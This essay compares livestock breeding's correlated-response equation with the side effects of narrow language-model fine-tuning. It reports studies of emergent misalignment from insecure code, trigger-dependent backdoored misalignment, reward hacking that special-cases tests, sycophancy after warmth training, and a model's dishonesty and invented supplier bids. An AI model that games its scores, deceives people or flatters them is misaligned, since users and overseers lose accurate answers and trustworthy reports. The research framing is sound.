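# Predicting the side effects of narrow fine-tuning with the theory of correlated response to selection

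## Selecting on one trait and fine-tuning on one task

Between 1964 and 2004, American breeders selected Holstein dairy cattle mainly for milk, and a cow's average yearly yield rose by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the time cows took to conceive also rose by about 30 days, although nobody is known to have selected for lower fertility.

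In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on 50 sample answers that showed a cooperative character. All three models then complied more with requests to harm a particular person or group, although the training did not target this behavior.

Geneticists call the lost fertility a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another. The counterpart in a language model is a side effect, a change in a behavior that the fine-tuning did not target. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it is narrow when the data cover one task, topic or behavior. Breeders have an equation that forecasts correlated responses from measurements taken before selection begins. That equation, or one with its form, might also forecast the side effects of narrow fine-tuning, but no published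 study appears to have applied the multi-trait version by name to fine-tuning. Using it there would require working out what its terms mean in a language model, then checking the result against experiments that researchers ran for other purposes.

A working forecast of side effects would be useful because those found so far have been hard to guess. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites two well-known examples. Training on insecure code led to broad misbehavior outside programming. Training on outdated bird names led to behavior reminiscent of the 19th century, which a developer checking a list of birds has little reason to test for.

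Dairy breeders were also slow to see their problem. The United States had no genetic evaluation of cows' pregnancy rates until 2003, and *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes breeding programs that favored traits easy to record and neglected health and fertility. The cause is clear in hindsight because the University of Minnesota has kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964, under the same management as a selected one. Milk yield and pregnancy rate stayed steady in the unselected line, so feed and housing can't be the main explanation.

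### Traits, populations and heritability

Milk yield is a quantitative trait, meaning that it varies by degree and that many genes and the environment affect it. *Gregor Mendel's legacy in quantitative genetics* (Mackay and Anholt, 2022) retraces how Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that Mendelian inheritance can produce such smooth variation. If a gene has one variant that raises the trait and one that lowers it, an animal's two copies allow three possible trait values. Five such genes with equal effects give 243 combinations and 11 trait values, and differences in feed, weather and illness smooth these values into a continuous distribution.

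For a breeder, a population is the group from which the next generation's parents come, such as a herd or a breed. The theory describes populations and is of little use for describing a single animal. It uses variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean. Part of a trait's total variance, V_P, comes from the environment and part from genes.

A parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene, so effects that depend on a particular combination of copies tend to be lost between generations, while the average effect of each copy is passed on with it. Additive genetic variance, V_A, is the part of the genetic variance due to these average effects. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, describes it as the variance of breeding values, where an animal's breeding value is the expected performance of its offspring.

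Heritability, h², is the ratio V_A / V_P. A heritability of 0.3 for milk yield means that 30 percent of the variance in yield in this population is additive genetic variance, not that 30 percent of a cow's milk comes from its genes. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* explains that heritability applies to one trait in one population at one time, rather than to a species as a whole. If a farmer gives every cow the same feed, V_P shrinks and the heritability of milk yield rises, even though the cows' genes haven't changed.

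Selection can change a trait even when its heritability is low. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* quotes a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of nonpregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period, yet that rate fell for forty years. Management, health and luck account for most of the variation in the records, but selection can still act on the genetic differences between cows.

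The single-trait breeder's equation is

R = h²S

where S is the selection differential, the difference in mean trait value between the selected parents and the whole population, and R is the response, the change in the population's mean from one generation to the next. Macmillan's *Genetically Variable Traits Change in Response to Selection* has a herd that averages 80 liters of milk and a farmer who breeds from animals averaging 120, so S is 40. Suppose the heritability is 0.3. Then R is 12 liters, and the next generation should average 92. The other 28 liters of the parents' advantage came from good conditions and lucky gene combinations, which the calves do not reliably inherit.

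The equation follows from the straight line fitted to offspring's trait values plotted against the average of their two parents' values. Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, in *Selection Response*, derive the line's slope by dividing the covariance of offspring with the parental average, ½V_A, by the variance of the parental average, ½V_P, which gives h². Moving the parents' mean by S therefore moves the offspring's mean by h²S.

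Breeders also calculate heritability from the results of selection. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* includes an exercise based on an Illinois corn experiment. The oil content of the kernels averaged 4.78 percent in 1897, the 24 plants chosen as parents averaged 5.2 percent, and their offspring averaged 5.1 percent. The parents exceeded the original average by 0.42 percentage points (S) and the offspring exceeded it by 0.32 (R), so the realized heritability is 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76.

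Hill notes that the forecast strictly applies to only one generation, because selection changes gene frequencies and therefore the variances. In practice, it often holds for longer. If heritability and selection stay constant, the mean should move by n times h²S over n generations, and the oil content of the Illinois high-oil corn line did rise almost linearly, from 4.7 percent in 1896 to 22.1 percent in 2004. The low-oil line soon leveled off because oil content cannot fall below zero.

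The equation can be used without knowing which genes are involved. Hill calls much of quantitative genetics a "black box" method, and this is its main attraction for people studying language models, because tracing a behavior through billions of parameters is even harder than tracing a trait to its genes. A second form of the equation, R = V_A β, makes the inputs clearer. Here β is the selection gradient, which is S divided by V_P, or the slope of relative reproductive success on the trait. The version for many traits replaces V_A with a table of variances and covariances.

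### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its parameters are the stored numbers used in that calculation. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, roughly half the parameters in a typical mid-sized model are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and about 38 percent are in attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

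Training changes the parameters by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on a batch of examples, computes how a tiny change to each parameter would affect that error, and nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces it. Common fine-tuning methods differ mostly in how error is defined. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains the three methods below from scratch.

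Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts with written answers. The error is large when the model gives the written answer a low probability, so each update, made to reduce this error, makes that answer and similar answers more probable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before training. Older methods first trained a separate reward model to imitate people's preferences. DPO instead trains the model directly on the preference data, as Kuwata et al. (2026) explain in *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization*.

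Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses scores and needs no prewritten answers. The model produces several answers to one prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) describes these group-relative scores as GRPO's substitute for a separately trained reward model. Hunter and colleagues used ten prompts per step in their GRPO runs, with eight answers to each prompt.

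Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which numbers training changes, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes the original parameters and adds a correction, built from two much thinner tables, to selected parameter tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-32 correction to it has only 262,144 to train. Hunter and colleagues used rank 32 throughout. For two of their three models, SFT on cooperation was a single pass through 50 answers in batches of eight, or about seven updates.

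Writers on AI have compared training to selective breeding, chiefly because a developer, like a breeder, chooses what to reward. GRPO resembles breeding most closely, because it scores a varied group of answers and gives the better ones more influence. But answers have no offspring, and gradient descent adjusts each parameter directly, whereas a breeder must wait for useful variation to appear. The comparison is of little use for forecasting until someone can measure counterparts of V_A and β in a model.

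### Measuring behaviors and scoring forecasts

A cow's milk can be weighed, but researchers mostly measure a behavioral trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with a judge model, a second language model that grades each answer against written criteria. Hunter and colleagues measured 24 traits this way, with at least 100 test questions per trait. Their judge discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest from 0 to 100.

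They then stretched the ends of the scale, so that a move from 95 to 99 counts for more than one from 50 to 54, and divided by the standard deviation of scores across prompts and trained versions of the model. On that scale, cooperation training raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations. Plant breeders similarly divide S by a trait's standard deviation to compare selection on different traits.

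Steering vectors can shift a behavior without training. They act on a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing text, which differ with every prompt, unlike the parameters. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations on prompts that express a behavior and subtracted the average on prompts that suppress it. Adding a multiple of the resulting direction to the activations at one layer strengthens the behavior, and subtracting it weakens the behavior. Since the parameters never change, a researcher can steer one behavior, have a judge score all the others (Ong and colleagues scored 67), and then switch the vector off.

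With measured shifts in hand, a researcher can grade a forecast. The usual grade is the Spearman correlation, written ρ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 when forecast and outcome put the behaviors in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. These five shifts are invented:

| Behavior | Forecast shift | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +0.9 | +0.5 |
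| Risk-taking | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Hedging | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Refusal | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Terseness | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The forecast reverses the order of the top two behaviors and of the bottom two. Each of those four is off by one rank, so the squared rank differences sum to 4, and Spearman's ρ for the five behaviors is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. For comparison, when Hunter and colleagues had a second judge model re-score 1,200 answers, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.92. That is good agreement between models, but the researchers only spot-checked the judge against human raters.

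A high ρ doesn't show that the forecasts have the right sizes or signs. Tripling every forecast in the table leaves ρ at 0.8 but makes the sizes badly wrong. Adding 1 to every forecast also leaves ρ at 0.8 but gives terseness the wrong sign, which refusal already has. It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds of forecast.

One kind of forecast identifies *which* behaviors will change. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a language model read a training dataset and list the changes it expects in a model fine-tuned on it, from most to least likely. Testers can use the list to choose what to check. A forecast of *direction* adds whether a behavior will rise or fall, and is naturally graded by the share of signs it gets right, which is four out of five in the table. Forecasts of *size* are the hardest, because they can be too large or too small even when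 the order and signs are right. Ong and colleagues treat size and direction as separate problems for steering because they found that size depends mostly on the behavior being measured, while direction depends on the pairing of steered and measured behavior.

The breeder's equation predicts both the direction and the size of a change, in units such as liters of milk or percentage points of oil. Hunter and colleagues graded forecasts for language models by rank and direction, so a forecast could score well on both and still be wrong about the size by a factor of ten.

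## Side effects found after narrow fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported one of the best-known side effects in *Emergent Misalignment*. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write programs with security flaws, the model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. A later article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes the design and extends the experiment to other data.

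### Insecure code and its controls

The training set paired 6,000 requests for coding help with answers that consisted only of code containing a vulnerability. The requests did not mention security, and the answers included no comments or warnings. In one example, the request is for a function that copies a file. The code copies the file but also lets every user of the computer change the copy.

After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new programming tasks. Betley and colleagues looked for side effects with eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 100, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers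 about 50 percent of the time after training on insecure code, while weaker models barely changed.

Some of this change could have been generic drift, the shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of the behavior it targets. As a control, like the unselected Minnesota cows, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests. Those models did not become broadly misaligned.

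The researchers also kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching. This prevented the misalignment too. Since the code was the same, learning to write bad code can't be the whole cause. The researchers suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters. The assistant looks malicious when it slips a flaw into code for someone who asked for help, but not when a teacher requests the flaw.

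This result complicates any comparison with breeding. A breeder can calculate the selection differential from records of the trait alone. Here, the two datasets contained the same insecure code as answers, but fine-tuning on them had different side effects. Any counterpart of selection pressure in fine-tuning would therefore have to account for the requests as well as the answers.

Betley and colleagues produced the same effect with plain numbers. They instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue number sequences. The resulting 14,927 examples often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction from the examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions imitated the format of the training examples. Models trained on sequences that GPT-4o had produced with no special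 instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, showed almost no misalignment in any format.

The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model, also became misaligned after training on insecure code. It had never had the safety training that companies give their chat models, so the loss of that training can't explain its misalignment. The exact rate of misalignment is uncertain because this version answered every question with code. The researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task, where insecure code and a misaligned answer are hard to tell apart.

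### Bad advice and the dispute over breadth

Fine-tuning on insecure code had a weaker and messier effect on open models. After this training, the chat version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time and incoherent answers 33 percent of the time. The general-purpose Qwen model of the same size showed no effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned models on ordinary text instead.

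GPT-4o wrote three datasets of innocent questions with harmful answers, one each on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Betley and colleagues reproduce an example in which someone asks what gear matters most for whitewater kayaking and is told that a helmet and life jacket "aren't strictly necessary". After training on one of these datasets, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions between 18 and 39 percent of the time, and under 1 percent of its answers were incoherent.

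The researchers scored how much each answer concerned the training topic, because a model that brought up dangerous sports in every conversation would not be broadly misaligned. In the model trained on sports advice, 90 percent of the misaligned answers were not about sport. The result was less clear for finance, because misaligned answers often mentioned money whatever the training data.

In a public exchange with the researchers, one critic disputed the word "broad". The critic pointed out that the 20 percent figure for GPT-4o came from hand-picked questions. On questions fixed in advance, the rate was 5.7 percent, against 5.2 percent for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The critic argued that the advice datasets gave higher rates because they resemble the test, since both consist of people asking in plain English what they should do. On this view, misalignment had spread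 between topics but hardly at all from code to conversation.

The researchers replied that they define domains by subject. By that definition, a model that has learned to recommend the wrong vitamin is far from its training data when it suggests starting a pyramid scheme or murdering a husband.

More data won't settle what "broad" should mean, but the complaint about hand-picked questions matters for forecasting. If researchers report the questions on which a model changed most, a theory fitted to their results will overestimate the typical side effect. The results will also lack the data most needed to fit the theory, on behaviors that did not change. Hunter and colleagues' fixed list of 24 traits is less prone to these problems than a collection of striking answers.

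The critic also suggested that misalignment spreads like any other concept, in proportion to how closely the model associates the training examples with the test. Some of Betley and colleagues' results fit this idea. When they required the insecure-code models to answer ordinary questions as Python code, all of the models gave misaligned answers more often, including those that had seemed unaffected.

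### Side effects of harmless data

Unlike insecure code or dangerous advice, the outdated bird names mentioned earlier give a reviewer no reason to worry. Yet a model fine-tuned on them took on a 19th-century persona (a consistent character made up of many traits) in another study from Betley's group (2025). *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* lists six datasets from that study, including one of city names. Their side effects ranged from period personas to a pro-Israel slant.

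Outdated bird names presumably appear mostly in old books, alongside old ideas about technology and society, which could explain the side effect after the fact. But the training could just as well have taught the model only a list of names, and a useful theory would have to predict beforehand which of the two would happen.

Researchers have measured the side effects of training for a warmer tone in more detail. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher collected real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' answers in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. The dataset had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then used supervised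 fine-tuning to train five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

The researchers then asked each model 1,625 questions with checkable answers about trivia, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised errors by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the rise depended on what the user added to the question:

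| Added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows in which the user states a false belief measure sycophancy. In a typical question, the user asked for the capital of France and said they thought it was London. The same training raised errors by 5 points in one situation and 12 in another, so a forecast of the increase has to specify the situation.

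Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning on these conversations would raise errors whatever the style of the answers. They rewrote the answers in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on them. Depending on the model and test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original's to 13 points below, so the warm style probably caused the increase in errors. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised error rates by 7 points.

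Training models to be warmer or colder resembles selecting the high-oil and low-oil lines of Illinois corn. If side effects followed a simple linear rule, cold training that changed style as much as warm training would have reduced errors about as much as warm training raised them. Cold training did not consistently have this effect. The error rates of Qwen-32b and GPT-4o stayed close to those of the original models, and Llama-70b improved slightly. Error rates that start low may have little room to fall, like the oil content of the low line, or the cold answers may have differed less from the originals than the warm ones did.

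Ibrahim and colleagues expected the side effect because warm language in human text tends to accompany a reluctance to contradict others, so a model that learns from such text may come to associate the two. This is close to the breeder's explanation of a correlated response, in which two traits change together because they share causes. The researchers also found some evidence that the association existed before fine-tuning. When they instructed two of the original models to be warm, errors rose again, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. If the link is already present in the original model, someone could try to measure it before fine-tuning.

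Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which had denied being conscious, to claim to be conscious. The fine-tuned model then expressed opinions and preferences that the original and control models did not, according to a summary in AI-Radar's *LLM Consciousness and Its Behavioral Consequences*.

### Reward hacking and a released model

The datasets described so far were experimental, and other language models wrote much of their text. Side effects also occur in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores. Reward hacking means exploiting loopholes to earn a high score without doing the intended task, such as by special-casing the tests that a program must pass. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied it in production reinforcement learning, which companies use to train real products, and found that it can also lead to broader misalignment.

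This can happen without anyone writing a bad example. The model finds the loophole by chance, the scoring program rewards it, and training makes it more common. Training on written examples of cheating can have a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues (2025), cited by Betley and colleagues, trained models on hacks of harmless tasks and found misaligned behavior outside those tasks.

At least one unwanted side effect has reached a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8.

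The removal lowered performance in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the High setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 did not show its predecessor's misaligned behavior in the simulation, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

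*Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on the card, suggests that removing the training also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The evidence is mixed. In a computer-use test with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.1 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.7. In a web-browsing test under the same conditions, Opus 4.8 did better, at 31.5 percent compared with 40 percent for Opus 4.7, although the attackers had developed their methods against Opus 4.7.

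The comparison between the two Claude models is also weaker evidence than the experiments with controls, because the models differ in far more than one piece of training. Anthropic gives no figure for how much of the dishonesty came from the business skills, and does not specify in the card whether the training used written examples or scores.

Some of the dishonesty may not have been a side effect. Lying to a supplier can be profitable, so if the training rewarded profit, it may have rewarded lies directly, just as a breeder who selects heavy cows also selects tall ones. Dishonesty would then be a side effect only where it earned nothing during training, such as in conversations with users. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds.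 That result fits either explanation, since the report does not trace the behavior to any particular training.

### Which behaviors move and which stay put

Betley and colleagues found that training can make a model more harmful in some ways but not others, which suggests that harmfulness is not a single trait. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions. The models trained to comply carried out harmful requests, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The critic's figures of 5.7 and 5.2 percent suggest that this difference in broad misalignment depends on the choice of questions, but the difference in refusals does not rest on those figures.

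Warmth training was also selective. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about the same on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have noticed little wrong with the other four models. Hunter and colleagues' cooperation training did raise compliance with harmful requests, even though cooperation sounds similar to warmth. The two studies used different models and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it would still be unwise to predict side effects from how similar two traits sound.

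The proportion of bad examples can also determine whether a side effect appears. Wang and colleagues (2025), in work summarized by Betley and colleagues, mixed insecure code with harmless examples and found that at least 75 percent of the code had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. Under a linear rule, halving the proportion of insecure code would halve the effect. The threshold may partly reflect the measurement, because a test that counts only clearly harmful answers would miss a smaller shift in the same direction.

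Side effects can depend on a single word in the prompt. Betley and colleagues trained some models that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. A tester who did not know the trigger would have recorded no side effect.

People who read the training data have trouble predicting these side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, machine-learning researchers examined 64 datasets and tried to pick out a behavior that each one induced. They were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The subject of a dataset is evidently a poor guide to its side effects. A better forecast would need to estimate which behaviors the data change directly and how much each of those changes affects other behaviors.

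## The correlated response equation and its record in breeding

Breeders predict a correlated response from the direct selection pressure on each trait and the extent to which a genetic change in one trait comes with a change in another. In the simplest case, with two traits and selection on only one, that extent is the genetic correlation.

### Genetic and phenotypic correlation

The genetic correlation, r_A, is the correlation between animals' breeding values for two traits, and ranges from −1 to 1. A table from Macmillan lists estimates of 0.69 for weight gain and efficiency in pigs, 0.42 for body weight and egg weight in chickens, and −0.38 for milk yield and percentage of butterfat in cattle. A breeder who selects cows for more milk should therefore expect the percentage of butterfat to fall.

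Genetic correlations between two traits have two main causes. One is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects both traits. The other is that separate genes tend to be inherited together, often because they lie near each other on a chromosome. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) note in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* that this second kind of correlation fades over generations as chromosomes exchange pieces and the genes separate.

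The phenotypic correlation, r_P, is the correlation between the traits themselves, which anyone can calculate from the animals' records. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, explains that it can come from genes, from the environment or from both. In symbols,

r_P = h_X h_Y r_A + e_X e_Y r_E

where h is the square root of a trait's heritability, e is the square root of the remaining share of its variance, and r_E is the correlation between the nonheritable influences on the two traits.

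The genetic correlation and r_P can even have opposite signs. Suppose two traits have heritabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, a genetic correlation of 0.5 and an r_E of −0.5. The genetic part of r_P is then 0.17 and the other part is −0.32, for a total of −0.15. Selection for more of one trait would increase both, although someone looking only at the records would expect the other to decrease. In practice the signs usually agree, so breeders with no better information often use r_P as a guide. The same caution applies to language models, since two behaviors that tend to appear in the same answers need not change together in training.

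### The formula for two traits

Suppose a breeder selects on trait X alone. The selection intensity, i, is the selection differential, S, divided by the trait's phenotypic standard deviation, σ_PX, so S = i σ_PX. The single-trait equation gives a direct response of i h_X² σ_PX. Because h_X = σ_AX / σ_PX, where σ_AX is the standard deviation of breeding values, this response equals i h_X σ_AX.

The next step is to find how much the breeding value for Y changes, on average, with each unit of breeding value for X. That slope is the genetic covariance of the two traits divided by the genetic variance of X, or r_A σ_AY / σ_AX. Multiplying the direct response by the slope gives i h_X r_A σ_AY. Since σ_AY equals h_Y σ_PY, the correlated response is

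CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_A · σ_PY

The intensity i measures how strictly the breeder selects. The term h_X measures how well an animal's record for X indicates its genes for X, and r_A measures how far those genes also affect Y. The product of h_Y and σ_PY is the genetic spread in Y, in Y's own units.

If the breeder keeps the top 20 percent of animals and X is normally distributed, i is 1.40. With the heritabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 and the genetic correlation of 0.5 used above, X moves by 1.40 × 0.4 = 0.56 standard deviations in one generation. Y moves by 1.40 × 0.632 × 0.548 × 0.5 = 0.24 standard deviations, more than two-fifths as far, even though the breeder did not select on it. If the breeder selects on Y instead, the formula also gives 0.24 for X, but experiments often do not show this symmetry.

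The correlated response depends on the square root of Y's heritability, so traits with low heritability can still change noticeably. If Y's heritability were 0.04, the figure quoted earlier for pregnancy rate in dairy cows, its correlated response would be 0.09 standard deviations per generation. This is still a little over a third of the original response, even though the heritability is less than a seventh of its original value.

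### Lande's equation for many traits

Most breeders select on several traits at once. For this case Russell Lande published a general equation in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the list of changes in the trait means, β is the list of selection gradients, and G is the table of additive genetic variances and covariances. For two traits, as Real (2023), in *Chapter 9, Population Genetics by Graham Coop*, writes it out, the equation becomes

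Δz_X = V_AX β_X + C_A β_Y

Δz_Y = V_AY β_Y + C_A β_X

where C_A is the genetic covariance between the traits. In each line, the first term is the response to direct selection on that trait and the second is the correlated response to selection on the other.

A breeder who knows only the selection differentials can calculate the gradients from them using β = P⁻¹S, where P is the matrix of phenotypic variances and covariances. The full equation is then Δz = GP⁻¹S. Lande and Stevan Arnold described in 1983 how to estimate β from data on individuals. *Visualizing Genetic Constraints* (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference between S and β with a population in which tall individuals do not reproduce. The parents are shorter than average, and also lighter because height and weight are correlated, so S is negative for both traits. But weight has no effect of its own on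 who reproduces, so its gradient is zero.

The numbers from the previous example show why this matters. With both traits measured in phenotypic standard deviations, G has variances of 0.40 and 0.30 and a covariance of 0.17, while P has variances of 1 and a covariance of −0.15. The breeder again keeps the top 20 percent for X:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Selection differential (S) | 1.40 | −0.21 |
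| Selection gradient (β) | 1.40 | 0 |
| Response (Δz) | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The chosen parents are slightly below average in Y, yet their offspring are above average. Applying the single-trait equation to Y gives 0.3 × −0.21 = −0.06, which has the wrong sign.

A trait can also move against the selection on it. Let X be milk yield and Y fertility, with the same variances but an invented genetic covariance of −0.20. The breeder wants more of both and applies a gradient of 1.0 to milk and 0.4 to fertility. Milk yield rises by 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. Fertility changes by 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, so it falls even though the breeder selects for it. To hold fertility steady, the breeder would have to raise the gradient on fertility to 0.67, which would reduce the gain in milk to 0.27. With no selection on fertility, the gain in milk would be 0.40.

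Selection cannot change some combinations of traits. If two traits have equal genetic variances and a genetic correlation of exactly 1, selection to raise one and lower the other by the same amount has no effect, because no animal has genes for that combination. Gaydos and colleagues call such combinations genetic constraints.

### The equation's assumptions

The equation is exact only under several assumptions. Genes must act additively, and breeding values and environmental effects must be close to normally distributed. The analysis must include every trait under selection that is correlated with the traits of interest. G must stay constant throughout the forecast, and offspring must grow up in the same environment as their parents.

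Breeders can't check the assumption about breeding values directly, because records contain only the traits. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, simulated a million individuals whose breeding values clustered around two peaks, as they might after a cross between breeds. The trait can still look bell-shaped in such a population, but the ratio of response to selection differential varied with the cutoff for choosing parents instead of staying constant at h². A heritability estimated under mild selection would therefore give the wrong forecast for strict selection. Selection also pushes breeding values away from a normal distribution, even if they start with one.

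Leaving out a trait can do more damage to the forecast. If an unmeasured trait has a gradient of 1 and a genetic covariance of −0.2 with Y, then Y will be 0.2 below its forecast, and the data on the measured traits won't explain the shortfall. Breeders are fairly well protected from this problem because they decide which animals reproduce and know their own criteria. They can also detect a change in the environment by keeping an unselected control line, as in the Minnesota dairy experiment.

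### Direction and size in controlled experiments

In experiments with controlled selection, the equation has usually predicted the direction of correlated responses correctly but has often mispredicted their size. Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, tested it on 16 traits of the plant *Brassica rapa*: height, three measures of flower size and the amounts of 12 scent compounds. They estimated G from unselected control plants, then calculated the changes the equation predicts for lines bred for tall or short plants.

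Height moved in the predicted direction in both lines, though less than predicted. Every other trait had a positive genetic covariance with height, so all of them should have increased in the tall line and decreased in the short one. Most of the scent compounds did, although about half the predictions were too uncertain to rule out no change. But flower size increased in the short line and hardly changed in the tall one.

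The researchers also used data from an experiment in which bumblebees, rather than people, determined which plants reproduced. Over nine generations, height and nine of the 12 scent compounds changed about as predicted, while flower size changed less. When Zu and colleagues split each prediction into its direct and correlated parts, the direct part alone was usually much too small and often had the wrong sign. Like fertility in the milk example, three compounds changed against direct selection, increasing although it favored lower amounts. Predicting the direction of change in these plants therefore required the covariances in G.

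With hoverflies as pollinators, the predictions were much worse. Flower size changed in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and only one scent compound had a predicted change that was clearly different from zero and consistent with the outcome. The researchers suggest that limited resources and self-pollination, which the equation does not account for, also affected the plants.

Fruit flies should be an easier test. Mackay and Lyman (2005) explain that their bristles are quick to count, that bristle numbers have heritabilities of about 0.5, and that the variation is mostly additive. Macmillan's table gives a genetic correlation of 0.41 between the number of bristles on the abdomen and on the side of the thorax. By the two-trait formula, each standard deviation of selection on one count should move the other by about 0.2 standard deviations.

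Clayton, Knight, Morris and Robertson tried this in 1957, selecting some lines for more abdominal bristles and others for fewer. According to Bohren and colleagues, thoracic bristles generally increased in the lines selected upward but did not decrease in those selected downward. The results were also erratic. Clayton and colleagues concluded that genetic drift may matter a great deal when the genetic correlation is low, since random changes can then hide a small correlated response. The results of an earlier experiment by Reeve and Robertson, on wing and thorax length in the same species, agreed well with the genetic correlation estimated before selection.

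Even in a controlled experiment, the predicted direction of a correlated response can be wrong. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II* (2020) compares predictions from a control line with the results of breeding for large and small bodies. Body size responded less than predicted, and maturity moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. Sampling error and drift could not easily explain the mismatch in the large line, though the evidence was borderline in the small one.

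### One generation and many

Forecasts of correlated responses get worse as selection continues. In *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition* (1960), Falconer treated growth on a good diet and growth on a poor diet as two traits. He selected one line of mice for growth on each diet and measured how growth on the other diet responded. Each line gave an estimate of the same genetic correlation between the two traits, so the estimates should have agreed.

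The two estimates were close for the first four generations, at 0.67 and 0.65. Bohren and colleagues report that they were 1.25 and −0.02 for generations 5 to 13. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the original measurements no longer described the mice. Falconer attributed the change to selection.

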